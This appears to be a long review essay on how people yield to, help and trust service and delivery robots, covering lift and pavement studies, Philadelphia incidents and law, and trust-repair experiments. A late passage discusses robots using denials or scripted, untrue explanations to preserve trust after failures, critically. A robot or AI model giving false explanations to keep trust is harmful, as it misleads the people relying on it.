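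An experiment with a real lift also suggests that people dislike a robot that takes their turn. In *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 30 people met a commercial delivery robot. A researcher steered it by remote control, and it did not speak. As bystanders, participants rated its acceptability at 4.1 out of 7 when it cut in front of them, 5.2 when it had arrived first but let them go ahead, and 5.3 when they had arrived first and boarded first. The last two ratings did not differ significantly. The bystanders apparently wanted the robot to respect the queue but did not need it to give up its own turn.

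### Should people see robots as equals?

Babel and colleagues argue that people's expectations may matter more than the robot's request, and that people may need to stop seeing service robots as inferior. If a robot does a human job with human responsibilities, or acts for a person, perhaps it should have some right to priority. They add that seeing robots as inferior could encourage people to bully them, for example by tipping over delivery robots.

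Part of their evidence is a comparison with an imagined human courier who behaved as the robot did. Among people who expected the robot to wait, heard its appeal and saw it wait, 68 per cent said they would yield to the robot and 86 per cent to the human. When the robot gave a command instead, the figures were 50 and 72 per cent. But participants saw the robot on video and had to imagine the courier, whom they may have pictured as friendly or overworked. They had also just answered the same question about the robot, which encouraged them to answer differently for the courier.

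A companion paper, *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024), makes the ethical argument more fully, noting that a robot may be a proxy for someone. Suppose a disabled person sends a robot to queue for food. Anyone who pushes in front of the robot also makes its owner wait, but may never think of the owner, because they are not there. Since bystanders often cannot tell whom a robot represents, the paper suggests that they give it the benefit of the doubt and treat it as they would the person.

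The paper's survey of 86 people supports the claim that absent people are easy to overlook. Participants read about conflicts with robots and self-driving cars and estimated how likely they were to give way. When the conflict was over a parking space, their estimates were 20 percentage points higher for a car full of passengers than for an empty one, even though the empty car might have been on its way to collect people. At a lift, estimates for a telepresence robot, which lets a distant person see and speak through it, were 14 points higher when someone was connected than when no one was. To make the absent person easier to remember, the paper proposes clearer signals on the machines, education for children, and public campaigns that ask people to imagine that the delivery is for them.

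This is a good argument for remembering the owner, but the lift experiment offers little support for treating robots as equals. The text that raised compliance described the robot as dominant and did not mention equality. The roles people gave the robot also did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall, 41 per cent called it a machine, 30 per cent an assistant, 16 per cent a tool and 12 per cent a servant. Only two people called it a colleague. People who expected a dominant robot may have yielded more because they thought it would take the lift whatever they said. Saunderson and Nejat's finding that a robot peer persuades better than a robot authority figure is better evidence for treating robots as equals.

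It is also doubtful that expectations mattered more than wording. Among robots that went first, a dominant reputation gave an advantage of 21 points with the appeal and 9 with the command. The average, 15 points, was close to the appeal's average advantage of 14 points over the command.

People can also give a robot its turn without thinking of it as an equal. In one survey scenario, a robot was already ahead of participants in a queue for food. They put their likelihood of accepting its priority at 83 per cent on average, the highest of all the scenarios, even though they gave the robot a lower social status than their own. One participant explained that it was collecting food for someone and had got there first. The ordinary queueing rule was enough to protect that person's turn. In the lift experiment, the same rule favours the resident, who called the lift before the robot arrived.

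### Who benefits when people step aside

Babel and colleagues suggest that people might gradually realise that giving robots priority is more effective for everyone. That isn't true in their own scenario, because the lift carries one passenger at a time whoever goes first, so yielding shifts the wait from the customer to the resident. In a building with forty such deliveries a day (an invented figure), residents would lose a total of twenty minutes a day so that the firm could deliver faster.

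Customers may not value this much. Kim and colleagues also had their participants order something and watch a video of the robot's trip on a phone. The participants rated the service no better when the robot cut in line than when it yielded or kept its place, and being able to see what it was doing at all mattered more. However, each version of the video lasted 35 seconds, so cutting in line did not make the delivery faster. The experiment therefore cannot show whether customers would prefer a ruder robot that arrived sooner.

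*The Human Behind the Robot* itself acknowledges that people might reasonably find it unfair to wait behind one of many robots that a rich person has sent on errands. If every robot could claim its owner's place in a queue, someone with ten robots could claim ten places. The paper also cites complaints that people who free stuck delivery robots are doing unpaid work for the company. In the lift study, Babel and colleagues add that an assertive robot could harm older people who need the lift or cannot stand for long, and that anyone should be able to refuse a robot's request without fear of shame.

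Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, object that the burden of adjusting to robots falls on the public. They use the term "robot privilege" for the expectation that people will yield to robots while robots rarely yield to them. From fieldwork with delivery robots in Seoul, they argue that even a polite recorded request can function as a command. They want designers to build robots that negotiate for space and adjust to people as well, which they propose as the opposite of a campaign for robot equality.

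An industry has tried to change such expectations before. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* describes how Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club in the 1920s, worried that publicity about traffic casualties would lead to severe restrictions on cars. His solution was to persuade city people that streets were for vehicles, which meant pedestrians would have to take more responsibility for their own safety. The comparison is limited because a slow delivery robot is far less dangerous than a car, but it is a reason to be wary when a change in public attitudes would mainly save a company money.

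The case for priority is much stronger when a robot carries urgent medication, an example that Babel and colleagues also use. People need to know that someone's treatment depends on the robot, as drivers do when they pull over for an ambulance, but they don't need to see the robot as an equal. The rule can also differ between buildings. Moe and Andrews (2026), in *Make Room for Robots*, classify lobbies and building corridors as semipublic spaces, where institutions set the rules of access. A hospital could give its medication robots priority at the lifts, while the residents of a block of flats could decide that food deliveries must wait their turn.

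A sign beside the lift could explain such a rule before anyone meets the robot. The short texts in the experiment did something similar, and people complied most when they knew that the robot might go first and it then asked politely. But if the hospital's robot will take the lift whatever people answer, it should tell them why it needs to go first rather than ask them to let it.

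## Delivery robots among pedestrians on city pavements

People on a city pavement meet a delivery robot without warning, whereas a hospital can put up a sign about its lifts. These pedestrians are bystanders, meaning that they meet the robot by chance and are neither its owner nor its customer, so they usually gain nothing from letting it pass. Researchers can watch what people do on the pavement, whereas participants in the station and lift studies only said what they would do. Most of the time, nobody on the pavement says anything.

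### Making way without being asked

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed Starship Technologies' delivery robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England. The robots are knee-high boxes on six wheels that weigh about 35 kilograms and carry goods from shops and cafés. The researchers filmed about 12 hours of video over three days, partly by placing orders and following the robot from the shop to the delivery point. They studied the clips movement by movement instead of asking people for their opinions.

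People rarely paid the robots much attention, yet they kept making room for them. Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post to let a robot by. Another, caught between a robot and a lamp post, twisted sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A restaurant worker putting out traffic cones beside an open basement door stopped, pulled in a trolley, and went back to the cones once the robot had room to pass. Pelikan and colleagues call this accommodation work. They argue that people on the street "grant passage" to the robots, and that deliveries depend on it.

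A window cleaner, one of the few people who spoke, stopped work and cleared a gap for the robot, but it slowed down where a person would have hurried through. The cleaner said "come on, then" and "hurry up", and gave it a little kick. A clip of the kick alone would look like vandalism, but the cleaner had just made way for the robot. Pelikan and colleagues write that accommodation does not imply acceptance. The online experiments likewise separated compliance from approval.

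These videos show how people make way but not how often. A field observation in Ulm, Germany, gives some idea, though for cleaning robots. In August 2023, researchers filmed 498 people walking through an underground passage where one of two robots was working. About 91 per cent looked at the robot and 55 per cent changed their path, nearly always while still more than 1.2 metres away. With the larger robot, which was about 1.5 metres tall, 64 per cent of people changed course, compared with 48 per cent for the smaller one. People looking at their phones changed course about as often as everyone else, but there were only 38 of them. The percentages are approximate because two coders who watched the same clips often disagreed about who had changed course.

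A test of a polite phrase on the street needs a baseline like this. If half of all passers-by move for a silent robot, and half also move for one that says "Excuse me", the phrase has had no effect. Most people also moved before they were close enough for a robot to need to speak. A spoken request would therefore mainly reach people who haven't noticed the robot, can't move or don't want to. It may help those who haven't noticed the robot, but it is useless to those who can't move, and only those who don't want to move are in a conflict like those in the experiments.

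People also found the robots' movements hard to predict. When one robot braked at some markings on the ground, with nothing visible in its way, a pedestrian walking behind it had to throw out an arm to keep their balance. Pelikan and colleagues found many such incidents and experienced some themselves. They note that a robot's routine for avoiding obstacles can make the robot an obstacle to others. A clear warning before the stop might have helped this pedestrian, but a courteous remark would not have.

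The English videos come from a few streets. A researcher with a camera followed each robot, which may have made people more obliging than usual.

### A thank-you at the crossing

Starship's advice to the public makes the robot responsible for giving way. According to Starship's *Robots ‘in the wild’* (2022), a robot that meets someone either slows down and steers round them or stops. On a narrow pavement it reverses out of the way. This is compatible with the English videos, because a pedestrian may still have to squeeze past a robot that has stopped as Starship promises.

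Starship tells pedestrians to carry on as normal when a robot is waiting at a road crossing, except at traffic lights. There, the company says, the robot "would really appreciate it" if someone pressed the button, and it might say "thank you". Pelikan and colleagues filmed a passer-by who interrupted their journey to press the button for a robot.

Thanking people after they help is one of the least troubling uses of scripted politeness. Unlike the premature thanks in the kitchen experiment, these thanks put no pressure on the helper, and someone who walks past hears nothing. If the robot says thank you at the crossing only when someone has pressed the button, it could also confirm to a puzzled helper that this was what the robot needed.

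The word "appreciate" is more doubtful, because the robot doesn't mind waiting. Pressing the button helps the customer, whose food arrives sooner, and the company, whose robot can start its next trip. "Please press the button so that this delivery can cross" would be just as polite and more accurate, though the favour is so small that few people would care about the difference. Starship also describes a better solution, already in use in some areas, in which its robots communicate directly with the traffic lights so that nobody has to press anything.

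### Which wording gets help from strangers

Someone who presses a button for a robot is helping it rather than giving way to it, and researchers have tested what a robot should say to get help. In *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans*, Alarifi, Silaghi and Rahil placed NAO, the small humanoid from the health-advice experiment, beside a door at the Florida Institute of Technology and controlled it from behind a glass wall. When someone came past, the robot said "Hi", asked for help in one of three ways, and pointed at the door. The passers-by learned of the experiment only afterwards, when they filled in a questionnaire.

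| Manner | Request | Helped | Found it polite | Found it convincing | Found it clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | "Can you open the door for me please?" | 8 of 15 | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Friendly | "You seem taller than me! Would you open the door for me?" | 7 of 15 | 100% | 74% | 94% |
| Indirect | "I cannot reach the door and it is blocking my way" | 4 of 15 | 87% | 34% | 66% |

The experiment measured what people did, which is rare in this field. But the differences in helping were not significant (p = 0.31), and with fifteen people in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant. The experiment also tested each wording on a different day, with the polite request in the morning and the other two after noon. The people passing at those times may have been different and had different amounts of time to spare.

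If the hint really is less effective, rudeness is probably not the reason, since 87 per cent of those who heard it found it polite. Fewer found it convincing or clear, which fits the concern that people can agree with a robot's hint and do nothing. A hint may be gentler than a direct request, but a robot stuck at a door needs people to know that it is asking for something.

How much the robot told people may have mattered more than how it worded its request. Alarifi and colleagues asked people whether the robot should have told them more about its abilities or what it would do next. Judging by their percentages, 6 of the 25 people who wanted more information had helped, compared with 13 of the 18 who did not want more. The difference is significant and much larger than any difference between the wordings. However, people answered after deciding whether to help, and those who had walked past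 may have used a lack of information as an excuse. An experiment could test this by having the robot add "I will go through by myself once it is open" to half of its requests.

The evidence is mixed on which kind of politeness works best. Alarifi and colleagues describe an earlier online survey by Srinivasan and Takayama (2016) that varied, among other things, the manner and size of a robot's request for help. Positive politeness, the friendly kind, was the most effective. But at the door in Florida, the friendly request did no better than the polite one, and the results of the medication-reminder experiment favoured negative politeness. Perhaps friendliness suits a robot that needs a favour better than one that interrupts busy people. People who imagine helping a friendly robot may also overestimate how willing they would be to help one in a corridor.

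The best wording may also depend on the country. Lanzer and colleagues (2020) found that politeness raised compliance among 56 Chinese participants but not among 34 Germans. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ, and an effect was harder to detect in the smaller German group. Still, the finding is a reason for a company to test its phrases again in each new country instead of just translating them.

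### Philadelphia in 2026

Some people in Philadelphia object to delivery robots. On 10 March 2026, Uber Eats began delivering food there with robots from Avride. Cuffe (2026), in *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder*, describes them as just under three feet tall, with animated eyes and a small flag, and able to travel at five miles per hour. They weigh about 150 pounds (68 kilograms), twice as much as Starship's robots. Roughly a dozen are in the city at any time, and Avride says its robots make an average of ten trips a day.

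People soon began to interfere with the delivery robots. In March, a pedestrian sat on one during a delivery. Eighteen days after the launch, someone kicked over another robot around midnight, as shown in a karaoke trolley's security video (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (Chebanenko, 2026) reports that the pair responsible eventually set it back on its wheels.

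Research at Temple University in Philadelphia suggests that friendly eyes would not protect a robot from abuse. Billy Penn (2026), a local news site, describes experiments in which Lindsay Ouellette tested what makes people willing to kick a robot. Offering them $100 had more effect than having the robot malfunction, and people were about as willing to harm a robot with humanlike features as one without. Her adviser, Donald Hantula, recommends leaving delivery robots as "rectangles on wheels". The experiments tested appearance rather than polite speech, and most pedestrians are not offered money to kick a robot, but the results are still evidence against assuming that a robot will be safer if it looks more like a person.

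The eyes can also give the wrong signal. In May, one of the robots collided with a car. A witness quoted in 6abc's *Delivery robot has run-in with driver in Center City Philadelphia* (2026) said it flashed heart-shaped eyes after the impact. If she was right, the display was unrelated to the collision, and a pedestrian who sees hearts on the screen cannot infer that the robot has noticed them.

In April, a delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington, 25, from behind at a street corner. She reacted by kicking it, and she said it came at her once or twice more. She had only a scratch. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) reports that hers was the first such incident officially recorded in Pennsylvania. Avride said its robot had made "minor contact" while completing a turn, and that the company had taken steps to make a repeat less likely.

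Gordon-Washington made perhaps ten phone calls over about half a day, trying to find out who recorded complaints. An Uber representative did not seem to know that the robots were in Philadelphia, and Avride offered to file a report with its insurer, although Gordon-Washington did not want to make a claim. The robots carry a phone number and a QR code that connect people to Avride. But a public authority that answers the phone is more useful than a robot's friendly face to someone who thinks that a 150-pound machine is malfunctioning.

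In the best-known conflict, a pedestrian blocked a robot that had not been rude. On 14 October, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communication at the University of Pennsylvania, saw a delivery robot and stood in front of it, as she had done many times since the spring. According to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026), police officers asked her to step aside so that the robot could complete its delivery. She refused repeatedly, and they arrested her for disorderly conduct.

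Marvin objects to companies that replace human couriers to increase their profits. Wilkins (2026) reports in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* that she told reporters the First Amendment gives her the right to demonstrate on a pavement, and that she planned to contest the charge. Uber denies that it wants to eliminate couriers and says the robots can handle only some deliveries. The dispute is about jobs, so a softer phrase from the robot would not address Marvin's objection, and she might reasonably find it irritating to hear "please" from the machine she was protesting against.

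Interviews after the virtual kitchen experiment also suggested that wording matters less than what is at stake. Marvin is an extreme case, and most pedestrians in Philadelphia presumably walk round the robots as people in England do. But someone who quietly makes way may still share her objection, and a company can't detect this if it counts only blocked robots and complaints.

A week after the arrest, Avride announced that its robots would also deliver for two other food businesses, Grubhub and Wonder. At the end of the month, the City Council was considering a tax on automated services, including sidewalk robots, according to PhillyVoice's *Philly considers new tax on Uber Eats robots and Waymo driverless taxis* (2026).

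### Who must give way

Pennsylvania legalised delivery robots in 2020. According to Pittsburgh City Paper, the law attracted little public attention at the time and passed mainly along party lines. Democrats called it a job killer. Nationally, much of the opposition to such laws came from unions and from advocates for pedestrians and accessibility.

Pennsylvania law treats delivery robots as pedestrians. According to *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, guidance for companies from the state transport department (PennDOT), the robots have a pedestrian's rights but must yield to all pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas, such as pavements and crosswalks. The company and its operators are responsible for meeting this duty, which they may also do by steering the robot safely round people. Violations can bring fines of $25 to $1,000, according to a department spokesperson cited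 in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Uber Eats robots are now rolling around Philly, delivering food*.

In Philadelphia, a delivery robot must give way to a person when their paths conflict on the pavement. Washington, D.C., has a similar rule. Under the D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device*, a robot has the same rights of way as a pedestrian, except that it must yield to traffic. It must also not interfere unreasonably with traffic, and must clearly display its operator's contact details.

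The meaning of giving way is less clear. An earlier draft of the Pennsylvania law, Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Pennsylvania 2019 SB1199 Amended* (2020), would have required robots to "yield or clear the right-of-way". A robot might yield simply by stopping, but clearing the way suggests moving out of it. The difference matters most to people who cannot squeeze past. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) recounts that the University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship robots in October 2019 after a student who uses a wheelchair reported that one was partly blocking a curb ramp. A robot that stops on the only ramp has yielded in theory, but a wheelchair user still cannot go first.

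The robot's duty to yield does not settle Marvin's case either. The law requires the robot to stop for her, but this doesn't mean she may keep it there for as long as she likes. She was charged with disorderly conduct, not with failing to give way to a robot. Since the robots have a pedestrian's rights, a prosecutor could compare her to someone who keeps stepping in front of a human courier and whom the police might also ask to move.

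The comparison is weak in one respect, because a blocked courier loses some personal freedom and a robot has none to lose. The delay instead affects a company and a customer waiting for a meal. Marvin was also protesting against the robots themselves, so standing in front of one was part of her message. These are reasons for the police to be patient when someone blocks a robot, but they don't establish a right to stop every delivery.

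### Asking a pedestrian to give up a right

When a delivery robot on a pavement in Pennsylvania says "Would you please let me go first?", it is asking pedestrians to give up their legal right of way. Such a request meant something different in the lift experiment, where the resident's claim to go first rested on the custom of queueing.

People often ask each other for such favours. A shopper with one carton of milk may reasonably ask to go ahead of someone with a full trolley. Both shoppers know whose turn it is, so the person with the trolley knows that they are doing a favour and can refuse. But many pedestrians will not know whether they or the robot has priority. Some may even assume that a machine with a company's logo and a confident voice has priority, and so hear its courteous request as a generous way of enforcing it.

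One way to test a phrase is to see whether it still works when pedestrians know they have priority. A robot could say "You have priority, but may I go first?" Some people would agree, especially if they were only chatting or looking at a phone. If far fewer agreed than when the robot just said "Excuse me", then "Excuse me" would work partly because people don't know the rule. No experiment described here has made this comparison, though it would be easy to run.

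A single step to the side is a small favour. The English videos show that people do this much without being asked, and a pavement would be impossible to use if everyone insisted on their rights. Robots differ from other pedestrians because one company can ask for so many of these favours. If a dozen robots each made ten trips a day and asked twenty people (an invented figure) to move on each trip, the company would be asking for 2,400 favours a day. Pedestrians who make way for each other share the inconvenience about equally over time, but the people who step aside for a robot may never order from it. The robot can return the favour only if it also makes way for them, as Starship says its robots do when they reverse on a narrow pavement.

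Robots should sometimes be allowed to ask people to move, however. If a group of friends is standing across the whole pavement, a robot that waits silently behind them may block a parent who comes up behind it with a pushchair. Saying "Excuse me, could I get past?" then helps the parent as well as the delivery company. The friends can still refuse, and the robot should turn round if they do.

Who benefits from the robot's request also matters. A guide robot asks people to clear the way for a blind pedestrian, who is present and has as much right to the pavement as they do, whereas a food delivery robot asks on behalf of a customer waiting at home.

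### Signals for people who cannot see or step aside

Pedestrians mostly need information from a robot. It can announce "I'm stopping" or "Turning left" without asking for anything, and it can say "Please go ahead" to remind people that they have priority. In England, a person walking behind a robot nearly fell when it stopped suddenly, which an announcement might have prevented.

Such signals matter more to some pedestrians than to others. A blind person cannot see heart-shaped eyes and may not hear a slow electric machine in traffic, so speech or a distinctive sound can be essential. A deaf person needs a light or a visible movement instead. A wheelchair user may understand the robot but be unable to turn sideways beside a lamp post to let it pass. The unspoken arrangement that works in the English videos depends on people who can see the robot, predict roughly where it will go and move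 out of its way.

If delivery robots talked to everyone they passed, the constant announcements would be tiresome on a busy street and could mask the traffic sounds that blind people use to find their way. A robot should therefore speak mainly when someone is close and the robot's next movement is hard to guess.

A robot that speaks still has to detect people. Gordon-Washington did not see the robot coming, and a warning might have let her step away. But if its sensors had detected her well enough to trigger an "Excuse me", the robot should have stopped as well. A warning is most useful once the robot is stationary or moving very slowly, for example when someone might back into it or trip over it.

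Narrow pavements are the hardest case, because a robot can give way, signal clearly and still leave too little room. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks* reports that Ben Waxman, a state representative, worries about robots sharing crowded pavements with café seating, pushchairs and wheelchairs. Cities in Pennsylvania cannot license the robots. But under the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Local regulation* (2020), a municipality may ban them from places where it decides, after consulting the operator, that they would be a hazard. Waxman has asked Philadelphia to use this power in the most congested parts of the city centre.

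## A polite robot makes a mistake and apologises

The robots at the station, at the lift and on the pavement needed people to do something for them. When a robot does something for people, they have to decide how much to rely on it, and it will eventually make a mistake. Polite phrasing before the mistake may lead people to expect better work than the robot can do, and an apology afterwards may restore trust that it hasn't earned. A phrase that raises trust is therefore not always an improvement, because that trust may then match the robot's actual reliability less closely.

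### What people expect from a polite robot

In *Impact of politeness and performance quality of android robots on future interaction*, Saeki and Ueda (2024) ran two online experiments in Japanese, with 80 people in each. Participants read 32 short scenarios. In one, they ask an android at a department store's reception desk where to buy a leather bag. The polite android bows, welcomes them, tells them the way and says it hopes they find a good bag. Other scenarios involved a sales clerk, a nurse giving directions to an examination room, and a doctor recommending exercises for back pain.

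Each scenario had a polite and a casual version, and the helper was either a robot or a human. Each scenario ended either in success or in a minor failure, where the advice didn't work and the person had to sort out the problem. The table gives the robots' average ratings in the department store, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first three rows come from the first experiment and the last two from the second.

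| | Success, polite | Success, casual | Failure, polite | Failure, casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the robot | 5.92 | 4.93 | 4.01 | 3.30 |
| Wanted to deal with it again | 6.15 | 5.33 | 3.35 | 2.66 |
| Thought it had helped | 6.59 | 6.33 | 2.90 | 2.59 |
| Expected a similar result next time | 6.28 | 6.23 | 4.83 | 5.04 |
| Expected a better result from a robot elsewhere | 3.69 | 3.98 | 5.27 | 5.28 |

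Politeness made people more willing to deal with the robot again, by about 0.8 points after a success and 0.7 after a failure. The failure had a far larger effect, lowering their willingness by almost 3 points. People also thought the polite robot had helped them more, although both robots got them equally far. Politeness made less difference in the hospital scenarios.

Saeki and Ueda's second experiment doesn't support the conclusion in their summary that people would return to a polite robot because they thought it would not fail the next time. After a failure, politeness had no significant effect on whether people expected a similar result again. It made them slightly less likely to think someone else would do better, but the difference was about 0.1 points across all the robots and humans, and there was none for the robots in the department store. After a success, people were significantly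 more confident that a polite helper would succeed again, but for robots this difference was about 0.05 points.

The two experiments also used different people, so nobody reported both whether they would return to the robot and how well they expected it to do. People may have wanted to return simply because the polite robot was more pleasant. That is a good reason to choose a robot only if it is at least as reliable as the alternative.

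Participants rated a robot's failure as more likely to happen again than a human's, with average ratings of 5.1 and 4.5. This is sensible, because a robot will probably run the same software tomorrow, while a human clerk may remember the complaint. A robot's promise to do better therefore contradicts what many people believe about machines.

### Why manners are poor evidence of reliability

A feature is evidence that a robot is reliable only if reliable robots have it more often than unreliable ones. A record of correct directions meets this test, but a polite greeting hardly does, because a company can install the same recording in a robot that is right 70 per cent of the time and in one that is right 99 per cent. The greeting could be a weak clue, since a company that takes care over its greetings may also take care over its maps, but a careless company can copy polite phrases at almost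 no cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop robot gives correct directions 70 per cent of the time, but its manners lead shoppers to believe it is right 85 per cent of the time. Checking the floor plan takes two minutes and always works, while a wrong turn wastes ten minutes. Shoppers who follow the robot lose three minutes on average (30 per cent of ten), so they would do better to check the plan. But they expect to lose only a minute and a half, so they follow the robot and lose an average of one minute more than if they had checked, or almost 17 hours in total for a thousand shoppers a day.

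The mistaken belief does harm here because it crosses the 80 per cent threshold, at which following the robot and checking the plan would take equally long on average. Shoppers who believed that the robot was right 75 per cent of the time would still check the plan, so their mistake would waste no time. Too little trust can also waste time. If a gruff robot were right 95 per cent of the time but shoppers believed it was right only 70 per cent of the time, they would spend two minutes checking the plan when following the robot would take half a minute on average.

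Saeki and Ueda's results give no reason to think that politeness alone shifts beliefs by 15 percentage points, but people trusted the politest robot arm more in the table-setting studies. A company that wants to know whether its robot's politeness misleads people could ask them how often they expect the robot to be right, then compare their answers with how often it actually is.

### When an expressive robot blunders

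Some designers hope that a lively, sociable manner will protect a robot's reputation when it makes mistakes. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* with 50 men who each talked to Pepper, the humanoid from the station experiment. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, while the other half met one that said the same things but stayed still. A hidden operator controlled both.

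Each man had three sessions with the robot. Each session began with small talk, followed by two joint decisions. In one, he chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for a different item. In the other, he ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing the robot's opinion. The robot behaved sensibly in the first two sessions. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted him and asked him to repeat himself.

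According to the researchers' own account, IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. Reported trust fell sharply for both versions, and the errors reduced the robot's influence over people's decisions by more than half. The results are less clear than Krueger's statement, quoted in Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, that a charming robot that slips up "pays a steeper price than a plain one".

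With the expressive robot, the men who lost more trust also followed its advice less. They showed more activity in brain regions that people use to work out what others are thinking, and higher levels of the hormone oxytocin went with lower trust. With the motionless robot, these links were weak or absent. The researchers infer that people treated the expressive robot's errors as bad behaviour and the motionless robot's errors as technical faults. This is plausible, but the evidence linking brain activity to behaviour comes from exploratory analyses, and all the participants were young men.

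The experiment also provides little evidence about polite wording, since both robots spoke the same lines. Most of the errors were also rude in themselves. A robot that nods attentively and then interrupts contradicts its own signals in a way that one that sends someone to the wrong floor does not. Still, the experiment gives designers a reason not to expect a sociable manner to make up for poor work.

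### Four things to say after a failed delivery

A robot's designer has to choose what it says after a mistake. Researchers call this trust repair, and usually compare apologies, explanations, promises and denials. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, tested these in an online game set in a hospital. Participants counted medicines, shown as coloured shapes, while robots took other medicines to patients' rooms. For each of 60 deliveries, the participant either sent a robot on its own or steered it by remote control. Robots on their own succeeded 75 per cent of the time.

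After each failure, an administrator reported the error and the robot gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers estimated the messages' effects with a statistical model in which a person's trust is either high or low, and they inferred which from the person's choices. People sent the robot alone on every simple delivery and 91 per cent of the complicated ones when their trust was high, but only about half the time when it was low. The model's estimates of trust rose and fell with the ratings participants gave after each delivery.

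| Message | Example | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "I didn't make a mistake. No one was there to get the delivery." | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery" | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | A smudge on the cameras caused the error, and a staff member has cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again" | 74% | 10% |
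| Apology and promise | "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." | 67% | 4% |

Of the messages, denial was best at preserving high trust, and the long explanation was best at restoring low trust. The apology with a promise was worst at preserving trust and did little to restore it. A successful delivery worked better than any message. It always preserved high trust, and it restored low trust 21 per cent of the time, twice as often as the long explanation.

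These figures are rough, because they come from only 16 people. Even if all of them had sent the robot alone every time, each message would have followed only about 60 failures, so a few decisions could account for the difference between 10 and 4 per cent. The robot also never stayed silent after a failure, so the experiment can't show whether an apology is better than saying nothing.

It also does not isolate the effect of saying sorry. Both long explanations said that someone had fixed or was fixing the problem, which is close to a promise. The two kinds of message that offered improvement were the worst at preserving trust where it was high, but the only ones that restored any where it was low. Perhaps people who distrusted the robots risked nothing by believing the robots would improve, while people who trusted them noticed when the robots did not.

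The promises were also hard to believe. A robot with a new name made each delivery, so the one that promised to do better did not make the next trip. The failure rate stayed at 25 per cent whatever the robots said. After hearing "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again" a few times, an attentive participant would have had good reason to ignore it.

An explanation may also need more time to work than a single delivery allows. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot teammate failed to come when they called it. Trust fell from about 8 to between 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, whether or not the robot gave a reason. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.9 among players who had heard a reason and to 6.2 among those who had only heard that the robot was busy. However, the robot had refused to help rather than made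 an error, and it helped normally afterwards, which gave players evidence for its explanation. An explanation from a robot that keeps failing might not have the same effect.

### When losing trust is the right response

The scoring system used by Mangalindan and colleagues suggests that a drop in trust after a failure is not damage the robot should try to repair, although they treat it as such. Participants gained 50 points when a robot delivered on its own, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 when they steered it themselves. With a success rate of 75 per cent, sending the robot alone was worth 12.5 points on average (three quarters of 50, minus a quarter of 100), so steering it was always the better choice. Sending it alone would have been better only if it succeeded more than about 87 per cent of the time.

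The participants who lost trust were therefore learning something true, and the denial, which preserved the most trust, also did the most to keep participants making the worse choice. Steering the robot took effort that the points didn't count, so some people may reasonably have preferred to send it alone anyway. But the example shows why a company should not choose its robot's messages by how much trust they preserve. In a real hospital, misplaced trust could leave a patient without their tablets.

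Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame away from a robot that is at fault, but they see no ethical problem with a true denial. If the robot couldn't make a delivery because nobody was in the room, a nurse needs to know this to arrange another delivery, and an apology for a mistake the robot didn't make would be misleading.

Explanations can also be false. In the game, the computer decided at random whether a delivery failed, so the explanation about a smudged lens was untrue. Participants had no way to check, and real users often wouldn't either. A company that learns from such experiments only that long explanations restore trust could write a few convincing ones and have the robot choose between them.

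### An apology helps warmth more than competence

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tracked people's trust in a real robot as it succeeded, failed and apologised. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot with an arm and a small screen for a face. In one task, it fetched foam bricks for a wall they were building. In the other, it went to count the bricks left in storage. In each task, the robot first succeeded and looked glad. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

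| Trust from 0 to 100 | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The students' average trust was 65.3 before they worked with the robot. It returned to almost exactly this level after the first apology, even though they had seen the robot fail. Naderi and colleagues calculate that the students regained 44 per cent of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38 per cent in the counting task.

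The researchers attribute the recovery to the apology, but every student received one, so it is unclear how much trust would have recovered without it. The students might have calmed down between the two questionnaires. They might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find when the robot made a sad face and they were asked to rate their trust again. A comparison group whose robot failed and carried on without a word would have shown how much the apology contributed.

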